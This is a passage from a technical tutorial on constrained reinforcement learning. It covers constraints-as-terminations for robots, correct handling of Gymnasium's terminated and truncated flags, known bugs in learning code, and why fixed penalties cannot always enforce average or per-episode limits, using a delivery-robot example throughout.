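Suppose a robot's joint torque should stay below 3 newton metres and its joint speed below 16 radians per second, and that both constraints have p = 0.25. On one step, the torque is 3.4 and the speed is 18. If the scales are 2 and 4, the program calculates:

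- torque: 0.25 × 0.4/2 = 0.05
- speed: 0.25 × 2/4 = 0.125

δ is the larger number, 0.125. The program multiplies the current reward and the value of the next state by 1 − δ, without drawing a random number or resetting the simulator. If the reward is 1, the next state's value is 80 and γ is 0.99, the learner's target falls from 1 + 79.2 = 80.2 to 0.875 × 80.2, or about 70.2. The violation reduces the robot's estimated remaining return by an eighth, but the simulation continues, so the robot can learn to recover.

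In PPO, this only requires multiplying each reward by 1 − δ and replacing the true-or-false end flag with δ. The method assumes that rewards are never negative, because scaling down negative future rewards would encourage violations.

The scale keeps the method sensitive to smaller violations as the robot improves. If the largest excess in joint speed falls from 4 to 1, the termination probability for an excess of 1 rises from 0.0625 to the maximum of 0.25.

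For their robot, Chane-Sane and colleagues set p to 1 for collisions and foot forces, which they called hard constraints. For the others, the soft constraints, they raised p from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. A soft constraint still lets the agent trade violations for reward. On the delivery robot's direct route, the first step costs 1 and the rest of the trip is worth 8, so the return is −1 + 8(1 − δ). With δ = 0.25 this is 5, which is still better than the permitted route's 2. The robot switches only when δ is above 0.625. (The robot's negative step rewards break the method's assumption, but the total from the violation onward is positive, so the calculation still works.)

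Chane-Sane and colleagues first compared methods in simulation, training the four-legged robot Solo-12 to walk on flat ground under more than 60 constraints. The table shows averages over four training runs.

| Method | Total reward | Time above the torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| Termination at any violation | 0 | Not reported |
| CaT with every constraint hard | 0 | Not reported |
| N-P3O, an adapted penalty method | 593.2 | 8% |
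| CaT with hard and soft constraints | 682.9 | 0.5% |

Ordinary early termination worked in Sun and colleagues' mazes but failed completely for Chane-Sane and colleagues, who suggest that an untrained robot always violates at least one constraint and so never gets any reward to learn from. An agent in a maze, by contrast, has only one constraint and starts in a safe place.

They then tested the trained policies on a real Solo-12, with ten attempts per obstacle for each of four training runs. The robot got past 79.4% of the obstacles and exceeded its torque limit 0.5% of the time. It climbed stairs from the front every time, but succeeded in only 42.5% of sideways attempts, often because it did not start climbing. When the researchers also made following the speed command a constraint instead of a reward, sideways success rose to 85% and overall success to 90.6%, but the robot exceeded its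 torque limit more often, 1.7% of the time.

Other groups have since used the method on different robots. Stępień, Kourdis and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors*, used it to limit the force of a robot's feet on the ground. For a simulated H1 humanoid, this reduced the share of time above the limit from 0.72% to 0.02%, but falls rose from 0.02% to 0.34% of episodes. They reported only the best of five training runs for each method, so small differences may not be reliable. On a real Solo-12, neither of the two policies trained with CaT fell in 20 trials. One of the two trained without it fell once, and the other made aggressive jumps that sometimes shut the robot down.

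*Autonomous Legged Mobile Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues, 2025) applied it to a four-legged robot with an arm in lunar gravity. On average, the robot placed its hand within 4 centimetres and 8.1 degrees of the target. A later paper on the same kind of task, *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026), notes that when several constraints are violated at once, only the worst violation counts. In the example above, bringing the torque back within its limit would leave δ at 0.125, so the learner would gain nothing immediately from fixing the torque until it had reduced the speed.

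### Tasks with several phases

In *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026), Belmonte-Baeza, Redondo-Verdú and colleagues reported a problem with how CaT scales violations. They trained a simulated spacecraft to approach a piece of tumbling debris, grip it between two arms and stop it from spinning. While it holds the debris, the spacecraft should move no faster than 0.01 metres per second. But it has to approach at about 0.1 metres per second, which exceeds this limit by 0.09.

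If the same limit applies throughout, the approach causes the scale to settle at about 0.09. A harmful drift that exceeds the limit by 0.01 during the capture then has a relative size of only 0.11. With p = 0.25, the termination probability is about 0.03, so the constraint has little effect during the capture, when it matters most.

They solved this by using two constraints, each with its own scale. A loose limit of 0.08 always applies, and a tight limit of 0.01 applies only while the arms touch the debris. The approach to the debris no longer affects the tight constraint's scale, so the same drift has a relative size close to 1. They also raised p to 0.5 for the tight constraint, which gives a termination probability of about 0.5.

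With this change, the spacecraft succeeded in 99.5% of 1,000 simulated trials. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues also trained a version with a single constraint whose limit switched from loose to tight on contact. That version always reached and gripped the debris but usually couldn't bring it fully to rest, and it succeeded in only 23.8% of trials. This result supports using separate scales, but it doesn't reproduce the calculation exactly because the single constraint used the loose limit during the approach. An approach at 0.1 would have exceeded that limit by only 0.02, so the scaling problem should have been milder.

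The constraint on the debris's spin needed similar treatment. The spin has to stay below a limit after capture, but it is much faster than that before the spacecraft arrives. Applying the constraint from the start would have cut the reward on every step of the approach, when the spacecraft couldn't yet influence the spin. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues therefore applied the constraint only after contact.

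## Recording the end of an episode correctly

Early termination deters an agent only if the learner assigns zero value to everything after the violation. This depends on which end flag the environment sets and how the learner interprets it.

### Why Gym split the flag

Gym's step function used to return four values, including a single flag, `done`, that marked the end of an episode. If a time limit had ended the episode, `info` contained an entry called `TimeLimit.truncated`, which many programs ignored. In July 2022 the Farama Foundation checked the top four search results for "DQN tutorial" (DQN is Q-learning with a neural network) and found that only one handled time limits correctly. According to Gymnasium's release notes for version 0.25.0, most deep reinforcement learning implementations are incorrect because they mishandle time limits.

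Version 0.25 introduced separate `terminated` and `truncated` flags, and Farama Foundation's *v0.26.0 Release Notes* announced them as the default. The developers had considered keeping four return values and replacing `done` with an integer or the discount factor. They rejected both ideas partly because old programs would have kept running without an error, and users might never have noticed that the value had changed.

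With separate `terminated` and `truncated` flags, the learner can use r + γV(s′) as its target after a truncation and r alone after a termination. The code does this by multiplying γV(s′) by `1 - terminated`. Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* describes multiplying by `1 - done` as the common error, because this also removes the future value when an outside time limit ends the episode.

### A violation marked as truncated

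For a constraint, the opposite error matters more. Suppose the episode ends when the delivery robot enters the forbidden area on step 2, but the wrapper sets `truncated` instead of `terminated`. The learner then adds its estimate of the forbidden area's value to the reward of −1. The table shows the result for two estimates, with γ = 1. The permitted route returns 2.

| Flag | Estimated future value | Target for step 2 | Value of the direct route | Preferred route |
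|---|---|---|---|---|
| `terminated` | Not used | −1 | −2 | Permitted |
| `truncated` | 9 | −1 + 9 = 8 | 7 | Direct |
| `truncated` | 0 | −1 + 0 = −1 | −2 | Permitted |

If the estimate is 9, the robot loses nothing by entering the forbidden area, so a penalty on the final step would have to exceed 5 to deter it, just like a fixed penalty without termination. If the estimate is 0, the wrong flag has no effect.

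The designer can't easily predict what value the learner will estimate for a forbidden cell. The episode ends every time the robot enters one, so the robot never continues from there and the learner never corrects the estimate. In a table, the estimate keeps its initial value, which is usually 0. A neural network extrapolates from other states. The state one step from the customer on the permitted route has a value of 9, so a network might give a similar value to a forbidden cell that looks much the same.

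In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) note that bootstrapping when an episode ends early requires reliable predictions, and they suggest varying the starting states so that the agent explores more widely. Starting some episodes inside the forbidden area would make the robot's estimate reliable, but the estimate would then be 9, which would no longer deter the robot from entering.

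If the ending is meant as a deterrent, the right flag is `terminated`, but the official documentation doesn't make this obvious. The Farama Foundation's page on `step` gives moving into lava as an example of termination, but says that truncation could indicate an agent "physically going out of bounds". *Handling Time Limits* similarly lists a robot falling down under termination and a robot going out of bounds under truncation. Going out of bounds is listed there because a boundary may be a physical restriction and not part of the task. For example, a robot that reaches the wall of a laboratory has to stop, although it could have earned more reward in a larger room. But a forbidden area is also out of bounds in the everyday sense, so a designer who follows this wording could choose the wrong flag.

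PettingZoo's wrapper for illegal moves sets both `terminated` and `truncated` to true. A learner that multiplies the future value by `1 - terminated` handles this correctly, but one that adds the future value whenever `truncated` is true would cancel the loss. A program that reads both flags should therefore give `terminated` priority.

### When a violation should not cost everything

Sometimes a designer has to end the episode but doesn't want the agent to lose all its future reward. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) studies agents that learn from a supervisor's emergency stops. Each stop ends the episode and gives a reward of −1, and the learner balances avoiding this penalty against staying close to an existing policy.

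When Pronovost and colleagues marked stops as terminated in a simulated lunar landing task, the agents learned to avoid stops even without the −1 penalty, and their success rate collapsed. The researchers therefore mark stops as truncated, which changes the target from −1 to −1 + γV(s′). The estimate V(s′) may be more reliable here than in the robot's case, because a stop can depend on the action. The agent may also reach s′ by an acceptable action and learn its value from there.

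Neither the terminated flag nor the time-out flag suits an agent that recovers after a delay. *ReBound* (Honda, Kada and Hosogaya, 2026) trains small racing cars that, after hitting a wall, back away under a separate controller and drive on. Marking a collision as terminated removes all the reward after recovery, which the paper calls a "hidden collision penalty". Treating it as a time-out keeps that reward but ignores the time the car loses. *ReBound* instead uses the value of the state after recovery, discounted by the number of steps the recovery took. With γ = 0.99 and an average recovery of 38 steps, that value is multiplied by about 0.68.

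In simulated tests on three courses, cars trained with the time-out target crashed in every episode. Cars trained with termination crashed in 70% to 87% of episodes, and cars trained with the full method crashed in 3% to 33%. The full method combines the new target with subtracting the average reward to stabilise learning. Without that subtraction, cars crashed in 50% to 97% of episodes.

A designer can also leave the simulation running after a violation. *Constraints as Terminations*, described in the previous section, and *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both do this. In the second, the learner multiplies the future value by a factor that falls exponentially with the size of the violation. Because the agent continues from the state after the violation, the learner can correct its estimate of that state's value.

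### A penalty that the learner never records

Even when the environment sets the right flag, a learning program can lose the final reward. Gymnasium's tutorial on action masking in Taxi, in the version for Gymnasium 1.3.0, updates its table of estimates only under this condition:

```python
if not (done or truncated):
```

Here `done` holds the `terminated` flag. The program therefore skips the last step of every episode, along with its reward.

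Suppose a designer uses this code for the delivery robot and sets a penalty of 1,000 for entering the forbidden area. Entering the area ends the episode, so the code never records the penalty, and the estimate for that action stays at its initial value of 0. Delivery also ends the episode, so the code never records its reward of 10 either. It records only the −1 for each earlier step. With γ = 1, the estimated value is −1 for the direct route, which has one recorded step, and −7 for the permitted route, which has seven. The robot therefore learns to enter the forbidden area, however large the penalty is.

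The tutorial's taxi still delivers its passengers because Gymnasium's Taxi terminates only on a delivery. Once the taxi is at the destination with its passenger, the estimate for dropping the passenger off stays at 0. The estimate for every other action becomes negative once the taxi tries it, so the taxi eventually chooses the drop-off. Bootstrapping then gives shorter routes to this state higher estimates than longer ones. The reward of 20 never affects the estimates, so the taxi would behave the same way if a delivery gave −20.

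The correct code updates the table on every step and leaves out only the future value:

```python
target = reward
if not terminated:
    target += discount_factor * next_max
q_table[state, action] += learning_rate * (
    target - q_table[state, action]
)
```

Larger libraries can have similar faults. *Fix two substantial edge cases in PPO's value target calculation* (MatthewCWeston, 2026) reported two in RLlib, Ray's reinforcement learning library. Both appeared when PPO relied entirely on one-step bootstrapping. A misplaced `terminated` flag kept the final reward from affecting the estimates of earlier states, so an agent could learn that the last step was bad but not that it should avoid the steps leading there. RLlib also treated truncated episodes as terminated.

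### Time limits

The right flag for a time limit depends on whether the limit is part of the task. If the designer wants the best result within a fixed time, reaching the limit is a termination, and the agent needs to observe how much time remains. Pardo and colleagues show why with a two-state example. In state A, the agent can wait for a reward of 0 or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It can't leave B, where it loses 1 on every step. The best plan is to jump on the last step, but an agent can't learn this without observing the time. Gymnasium's `TimeAwareObservation` wrapper adds the current time step to the observation.

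Early termination is a weak deterrent near such a limit, as in the 1,000-turn game in the previous section. In Pardo and colleagues' experiments, the simulated robot Hopper learned to dive forward just before the limit, gaining some distance before its fall could reduce its reward.

If a time limit exists only to restart training from time to time, reaching it is a truncation. When the limit was treated this way, an agent trained on Hopper in episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps.

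Marking such a time limit as terminated gives the learner conflicting targets for the same state. Suppose the delivery robot waits at the depot, which has a value of 2. The target for waiting is −1 + 2 = 1 on most steps but −1 when time runs out. If the robot can't observe the time, its estimate ends up between the two.

The choice between termination and truncation also affects how large a final fine must be. Without discounting, the untrained robot in the previous section needed a fine above 13 to make entering the forbidden area worse than wandering for 15 steps. With γ = 0.99, the threshold is about 12 if the 15-step limit counts as termination. If the limit counts as truncation, wandering is worth −100, because the losses continue indefinitely, and the fine must exceed about 99.

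### Automatic resets

Learning programs often run many copies of an environment at once and reset each copy automatically when its episode ends. The reset can replace the observation that the learner needs to compute V(s′). *Deep Dive* (Towers, 2025) describes two ways to handle automatic resets in Gymnasium.

In *same-step* mode, the call that ends an episode returns the first observation of the next one and puts the final observation in `info["final_obs"]`. Suppose time runs out just as the robot comes within one step of the customer. The correct target is −1 + 9 = 8, but a learner that uses the returned observation adds the depot's value instead and gets −1 + 2 = 1. When a violation terminates the episode, this mistake doesn't affect the target, because the learner doesn't use V(s′).

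In *next-step* mode, the default since Gymnasium 1.0, the call that ends an episode returns the final observation. The next call ignores the agent's action and resets the environment. The learner must exclude that call from training, or it will record a move from the end of one episode to the start of the next. *The Value of Autoresetting* recommends next-step mode for environments that are slow to reset, and same-step mode where simpler training code matters more.

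Libraries store the final observation under different names. OmniSafe, a library for constrained reinforcement learning, uses `final_observation` (*Safety Gymnasium Environment*). Stable-Baselines3 uses `terminal_observation`. After a time-out, it estimates the value of that observation and adds the discounted estimate to the last reward (*Source code for stable_baselines3.common.on_policy_algorithm*). *Bridging the Gap* (2026), a paper on training legged robots, says that adding the estimate to the reward works less well for algorithms that reuse old experience, because the stored estimate goes out of date. Its method stores the final state instead and recalculates the value during training.

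### A two-state test

A simple check in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is that the target for each terminal step should equal the reward for that step. This check finds unwanted bootstrapping but could miss the fault in the Taxi tutorial, where the program never calculates a target for the last step.

You can test the whole program on a tiny environment with known values. The agent starts in state A, and any action takes it to state B with a reward of 0. Any action in B is a violation, which gives a reward of −10 and terminates the episode. With γ = 0.99, the value of B is −10 and the value of A is 0.99 × −10 = −9.9.

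The initial estimates should not be 0, because that could hide a wrong flag. If every estimate in a table starts at 5, different faults give different results:

| Learned value of A | Learned value of B | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| −9.9 | −10 | The program is correct |
| 4.95 | 5 | The learner skips the last step |
| 0 | −10 | The final reward doesn't reach earlier states |
| −5.00 | −5.05 | The learner adds the untrained value of the final state |
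| About −497 | About −503 | The learner adds the value of the next episode's first state |

The RLlib user found the lost reward with a similar test, described in the forum post *PPO bug*. The test environment had two states and a final reward of 1. The current estimate for the second state was 0.95, so the target for the first should have been 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.94, but the library returned 0.

To test truncation as well, the designer can use a single state that gives a reward of 1 on every step, with an external limit of 10 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the correct value is 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. A learner that treats the limit as termination learns a value of about 9.2.

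## When no fixed penalty gives the required behaviour

Most of the calculations so far assumed that the designer wanted no violations at all. Suppose instead that the designer accepts an average of up to 0.01 violations per episode. The narrow aisle returns 7 but averages 0.02 violations, twice the limit. The permitted route has no violations but returns only 2. The best policy chooses between them at random with equal chances, which gives an average of 0.01 violations and a return of (7 + 2) / 2 = 4.5. (The direct route is a poor use of the allowance. The robot could take it on only 1% of trips, for an average return of 2.05.)

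No fixed penalty teaches the robot to do this. If it takes the aisle on a share q of its trips and loses p per violation, its expected return is

2 + q(5 − 0.02p)

When p is below 250, the bracket is positive and the robot does best with q = 1. When p is above 250, the bracket is negative and q = 0 is best. At exactly 250 the bracket is zero, and every value of q gives the same return.

| Penalty p | Always permitted route | Half and half | Always aisle | Best choice |
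|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 3.5 | 5 | Always aisle |
| 249 | 2 | 2.01 | 2.02 | Always aisle |
| 250 | 2 | 2 | 2 | All tie |
| 300 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | Always permitted route |

Even at 250, the robot has no reason to use the aisle on exactly half of its trips. The tie also stays at 250 if the designer changes the limit. With a limit of 0.005 the robot should use the aisle on a quarter of its trips, and with 0.015 on three quarters, but a penalty of 250 doesn't distinguish between these limits. The penalty only sets how much reward the robot loses per violation, and the robot still chooses how many violations to commit.

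Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) write in *CSPO* that, in practice, penalty methods produce either overly cautious policies or persistent violations unless the penalty is carefully tuned. The aisle example has the same two outcomes, but tuning doesn't help there because no fixed penalty produces behaviour between them.

### Why the best policy may have to randomise

Altman's book shows that a policy in a CMDP may need to randomise. Each deterministic policy has one average return and one average cost, and the cost limit can fall between the costs of two such policies. Only a mixture of the two then has an average cost equal to the limit.

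*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, an essay by Csaba Szepesvári, gives a two-state example in which only the first step counts. An agent that starts on the left can stay there and get nothing, or move right for a reward of 1. Moving right also gives −1 on a second signal, whose average must be at least 0. An agent that starts on the right gets 1 on both the reward and the second signal.

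If three quarters of episodes start on the left, the other quarter contribute 0.25 to the second signal. The agent can therefore move right in one third of the episodes that start on the left, since 0.75 × 1/3 = 0.25. If half start on the left, it can move right in all of those. The best policy depends on how often each starting state occurs, even though the agent can see which one it is in.

Little randomness is needed. According to Altman's book, a CMDP with n constraints has a best policy that randomises in at most n states. The delivery robot has one constraint and randomises only at the depot.

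Randomising can still be hard to justify. According to the essay, if a program chooses at random what a customer sees, people will ask who is accountable and how to explain the result. A designer who insists on one fixed route gets a return of 2 instead of 4.5. In that case a penalty above 250 works, because the best deterministic policy is to take the permitted route every time.

### Points that a weighted sum cannot reach

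A graph helps explain why penalties fail here. Each policy is a point, with its average violations on the horizontal axis and its return on the vertical axis. For a penalty p, the best policies are the last points that a straight line with slope p touches as it slides upward.

The line can touch only the *convex envelope*, which is the upper edge of the shape formed by stretching a string around all the points. For the robot, one segment of this edge runs from the permitted route at (0, 2) to the aisle at (0.02, 7), with a slope of 5 / 0.02 = 250, and the half-and-half policy is in the middle of it. A line with slope 250 touches the whole segment, while a line with any other slope touches only a corner.

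No penalty can make a point below the envelope even tie for best. Suppose the designer requires a fixed route and opens a wider aisle, which takes 6 steps and has a 1% chance of a slip. Its return is 4 and it averages 0.01 violations, so it is the best fixed route within the limit. To beat the permitted route, 4 − 0.01p must be above 2, which requires p below 200. To beat the narrow aisle, 4 − 0.01p must be above 7 − 0.02p, which requires p above 300, so no penalty satisfies both conditions.

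If the wider aisle took 5 steps and gave a return of 5, it would be above the line between the other two routes, and any penalty between 200 and 300 would select it. Whether a suitable penalty exists therefore depends on the shape of the trade-off. Ramirez and colleagues note that checking this shape near the limit would require solving the constrained problem first.

Their own example has no robot and no randomness. A program must choose a number x between 0 and π/2 that makes cos x as small as possible while keeping sin x at or below a limit. If the limit is 0.5, the answer is x = π/6, where cos x is 0.87. With a fixed penalty coefficient c, the program instead minimises

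cos x + c sin x

For every c, the graph of this sum between 0 and π/2 is concave (it curves downward), so its lowest point is at one end. If c is below 1, the program chooses π/2, where sin x is 1, twice the limit. If c is above 1, it chooses 0, where sin x is 0 and cos x is 1, its worst possible value. At c = 1 the two ends tie, but π/6 is worse than both.

A natural candidate for c is the Lagrange multiplier at the solution, which is 0.58 here. With this coefficient, the sum has zero slope at π/6, but that point is a maximum, so the solution to the constrained problem is the worst possible choice for minimising the penalised sum.

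### The other objections to fixed penalties

Ramirez and colleagues' second objection is the effort of tuning, which grows with several constraints because the designer has to choose all the coefficients together. In their classification test with the 70% target, they tried 20 coefficients over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest gave averages of at most 54%, and the six largest gave at least 75%. They also tried 20 step sizes for an adaptive penalty, and 15 reached the target. At the target, the adaptive method was 84% accurate, compared with 74% for the closest fixed penalty that met the requirement.

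This test is weaker evidence than the cosine example. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search between two of their coefficients might have found one that worked.

A third objection to penalties is that they leave the requirement unstated. For example, a language model penalised for each unsafe response may still give a few if that makes it slightly more helpful, although nobody decided to allow this. With a stated limit on unsafe responses, anyone can check whether the model complies.

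They don't object to penalties for soft preferences, or where no clear threshold exists. They also exempt classical penalty methods, which penalise only the excess over a limit. Suppose the designer subtracts 300 times the amount by which a policy's average violations exceed 0.01. Always taking the aisle then scores 7 − 3 = 4, and always taking the permitted route scores 2. The required policy, which takes each half the time, scores highest at 4.5. Any multiplier above 250 would also make it the best policy.

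But an environment can't apply this penalty step by step, because the excess depends on the policy's average over many episodes. The learning algorithm has to estimate that average, as Wolf and colleagues' algorithm does for its squared penalty.

### Zero duality gap

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves a theorem that seems to contradict these examples. It describes the constrained problem as equivalent to one with suitably weighted rewards.

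The theorem compares the best return within the limit with an upper bound on it. To find the bound for the robot, the designer picks a penalty p and calculates the highest possible value of

return − p × (average violations − 0.01)

The second term is zero or positive for any policy within the limit, so this maximum is at least the best return such a policy can achieve. The *dual problem* is to find the penalty that makes this upper bound as low as possible.

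| Penalty p | Permitted route | Aisle | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| 100 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 250 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 400 | 6 | 3 | 6 |

The lowest bound is 4.5, which equals the return of the half-and-half policy, so the difference between the two, called the *duality gap*, is zero. Paternain and colleagues prove that the gap is zero for every CMDP with bounded rewards that meets Slater's condition, which requires some policy to satisfy every constraint by a positive margin. The robot's problem meets this condition because the permitted route has no violations and the limit is 0.01. If the limit were zero, no policy could stay below it, so the theorem would not apply.

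The proof describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. For any weighted average of two policies' frequencies, some third policy has exactly those frequencies. Return and cost are sums weighted by these frequencies, so the third policy's return and cost are the same weighted average of the first two policies' returns and costs. Every point on the trade-off curve therefore lies on the convex envelope.

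The theorem and the cosine example are compatible because the theorem assumes that the agent may use any randomised policy, while the cosine example allows only a single x. The lowest achievable cosine is 0.87, but the dual problem gives a bound of 0.5, so the gap is 0.37. If x could be 0 half the time and π/2 the other half, the averages of sin x and cos x would both be 0.5 and the gap would disappear. Similarly, when the wider aisle returns 4, a robot restricted to fixed routes has a gap of 0.5.

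A neural network can't represent every policy exactly. Paternain and colleagues show that a flexible enough network can make the gap as small as desired. The approximation matters more with a long horizon. If the network can match any policy's action probabilities to within ε, its frequencies differ from that policy's by at most ε / (1 − γ), which is 100ε when γ = 0.99.

The theorem also assumes a single set of transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example where a transition probability is known only to lie within a range and the gap is positive. The gap disappears when the range shrinks to a single value.

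### The right value without the right policy

Even when the gap is zero, solving the dual problem may not produce a usable policy. For the robot, it correctly gives a penalty of 250 and a value of 4.5. But if a designer then trains the robot with that penalty, the tie returns, and always taking the aisle is as good as any other policy even though it breaks the limit.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) explains why a fixed penalty can fail. Every solution of the constrained problem is among the best policies for the correctly weighted reward, but other policies may be equally good for that reward and still break the constraint. Such a policy must exist whenever the constrained problem has only randomised solutions, because the weighted problem is an ordinary MDP and so has a deterministic best policy. Szepesvári's essay calls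 overlooking this the "scalarization fallacy".

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to monitor two regions. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at a base. From the base it has to go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. An optimal policy is to choose between the two available options with equal probability at every step, so that the agent spends exactly a third of its time in each region and a third at the base.

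Suppose each step at the base earns 1 and each step in a region earns that region's weight. If both weights are below 1, the agent returns to the base at every opportunity and spends half its time there, leaving too little time for the regions. If one region's weight is above 1 and higher than the other's, the agent goes to that region and never leaves. If both weights are 1, every policy earns the same.

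### Budgets that depend on history

A per-episode limit causes a different problem. Suppose an episode is a shift of three deliveries, and the robot may enter the forbidden area at most once per shift. The best plan is to take the direct route once and the permitted route twice, for a return of 7 + 2 + 2 = 11.

A fixed penalty below 5 leads to three direct trips, and one above 5 leads to none. Randomising doesn't solve the problem either. If the robot took the direct route with probability one third on each delivery, it would average one entry and a return of 11 per shift, but it would enter the area more than once in 26% of shifts.

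The robot needs to know whether it has already used its entry. As in Sun and colleagues' early-terminated MDP, the solution is to include the budget in the state. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, do this without ending the episode. They add the remaining budget z to the observation and update it after every step:

z′ = (z − cost) / γ_c

Here γ_c is the discount factor for costs, and z starts at the designer's limit. While z is at least zero, the agent gets its normal reward. Once z is negative, the reward is minus infinity in the theoretical version and −n in the practical version, where n is a large constant.

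With undiscounted costs, the method needs only a few lines in a Gymnasium wrapper:

```python
def step(self, action):
    obs, reward, terminated, truncated, info = self.env.step(action)
    self.budget -= info.get("cost", 0)
    if self.budget < 0:
        reward = -self.n
    obs = np.append(obs, self.budget)
    return obs, reward, terminated, truncated, info
```

The wrapper's `reset` function also has to restore the budget and add it to the first observation, and the declared observation space needs one more number.

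On the three-delivery shift, the robot starts with z = 1. It takes the direct route once, which reduces z to 0, so another entry would incur a penalty of n. With n = 100, it takes the permitted route for the other two deliveries and gets a return of 11 on every shift. Any sufficiently large n works, so the designer doesn't have to tune it exactly.

Sootla and colleagues prove that for any finite n, the best policy depends only on the current state and z, so standard algorithms apply. As n grows, the best achievable value approaches that of the version with infinite penalties. They also found that an agent trained with one budget could work with others, and that starting each training episode with a random budget trains the agent to handle a range of them.

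Like early termination, this method applies the limit to each episode rather than to the average. With a budget of 0.01 per trip and a large enough n, the robot would always use the permitted route and get a return of 2, although the CMDP allows 4.5.

### Changing the penalty for an exceeded budget

With a flat penalty of −n, a robot that has exceeded its budget receives −n at every step whatever it does, so it has no reason to avoid further violations. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) keeps the accumulated cost in the state but makes the penalty depend on the cost. When the agent first exceeds its budget, it loses a weight λ times the total cost so far, and after that it loses λ times each new cost.

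If the budget is three entries and the robot makes five, it loses nothing for the first three, 4λ at the fourth and λ at the fifth, so it still benefits from avoiding a sixth. In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) consider this penalty better than the flat one but point out that it jumps at the limit, and a value function has to approximate that jump.

Their own method keeps rewards and costs separate and limits the expected amount by which the cost exceeds the budget. They compared it with a version that limits only the average cost. In the test task, a simulated car drives to a series of goals with a cost budget of 25 per episode, and both versions could observe the cost so far.

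| Limit on | Average return | Average cost | Episodes over budget | Average cost of those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 |
| Expected excess over the budget | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |

Limiting the excess reduced the return by only 2%. The comparison also shows that including the budget in the state isn't enough. The first car observed its remaining budget but had no incentive to stay within it on any particular trip.

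Moghimi and Ávila Pires also found that agents did much worse with a discounted budget like the one in Sootla and colleagues' formula. Dividing the budget z by γ_c at every step makes early costs grow. With γ_c = 0.99, a cost of 1 on the first step lowers z by about 150 after 500 steps, so the agent has to learn from a very wide range of values.

### A richer state and the reward hypothesis

Szepesvári's essay concludes that the reward hypothesis appears limiting for problems with constraints on expected totals, because combining the rewards into one is not enough. This conclusion rests on the result that a CMDP can't be rewritten as an MDP with the *same* states and actions, so a natural response is to change the states.

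For the aisle with a limit of 0.01, the designer could add a trip counter to the observation and apply a penalty of 300 per slip on odd-numbered trips only. The robot would then use the aisle on even trips and the permitted route on odd ones, without randomising. It would average 0.01 violations and a task return of 4.5. But the designer has to know the 2% slip rate to work out that the robot should use the aisle on every second trip, so this reward only encodes a solution the designer already has.

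A running total of the agent's shortfall avoids this. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues use the penalty weight as that total. They add it to the state and keep adjusting it after training, raising it when the agent falls behind on a requirement and lowering it when the agent is ahead. The delivery robot would use the aisle while the weight was below 250 and the permitted route while it was above, and would average 0.01 violations in the long run. The designer can't stop the adjustment and keep the latest policy, because no single policy along the way is the solution. In a larger monitoring task with four regions, all 100 test runs met every requirement.

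In that method the reward still changes with the weight. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, come closer to an ordinary reward formulation. Their state includes the total excess so far, z, which for the robot would be the number of slips minus 0.01 per trip. The reward is a fixed function of this larger state:

r + Φ(z) − Φ(z′)

Φ is zero when there is no excess, curves upward as z rises to W, and then continues in a straight line with slope Λ. This resembles the earlier potential-based shaping, which couldn't enforce a constraint because the robot got back what it had lost. The terms cancel here too, except for the last one, so the total is the task reward minus Φ at the final z. The final z depends on how many violations occurred.

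Suppose Λ = 500 and W = 20. The slope of Φ is then 25z up to z = 20, and it reaches 250 at z = 10, so the robot does best to finish about 10 slips over the limit. Over 10,000 trips that means about 110 slips instead of the 100 allowed, or 0.011 per trip, and over a million trips the average is 0.01001. The designer only has to set Λ well above 250, without knowing the slip rate or finding the exact penalty.

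Yu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, both the lost reward and the excess violations grow roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so their averages per step shrink toward zero. But the problem their algorithm has to solve is large. For 10,000 steps, it has to consider about four million possible values of z for each original state.

The essay and the reply are therefore both right, but about different problems. A single reward can't express the limit using the original states, but it can, at least approximately, once the state records past violations. The designer still has to supply the limit, either as a starting budget or as an allowance per step. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Bowling, Martin and colleagues, takes a similar view of the wider debate and sets out to specify which requirements a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold, rather than simply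 confirming or rejecting it.

### What a penalty can express

The table assumes that the agent finds the best policy for its reward, which it may not do in practice.

| Requirement | Fixed penalty on the original state | With past violations in the state |
|---|---|---|
| Accept a violation only if it gains more than a stated amount | Exact, with that amount as the penalty | Not needed |
| No violations, when the agent can always avoid them | Exact with a large enough penalty, as Massiani and colleagues prove for deterministic tasks | Not needed |
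| An average limit that only a randomised policy uses fully | At best a tie with policies that break the limit or waste the allowance | Approximate, with a running total across episodes |
| The best deterministic policy under an average limit | Exact only if the policy is at a corner of the convex envelope | Not needed if a policy with memory is acceptable |
| At most k violations in every episode | Generally impossible for k of 1 or more if the constraint is tight | Exact with a large enough penalty, if the agent can be certain of staying within the budget |

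## Returning costs separately and training against a limit

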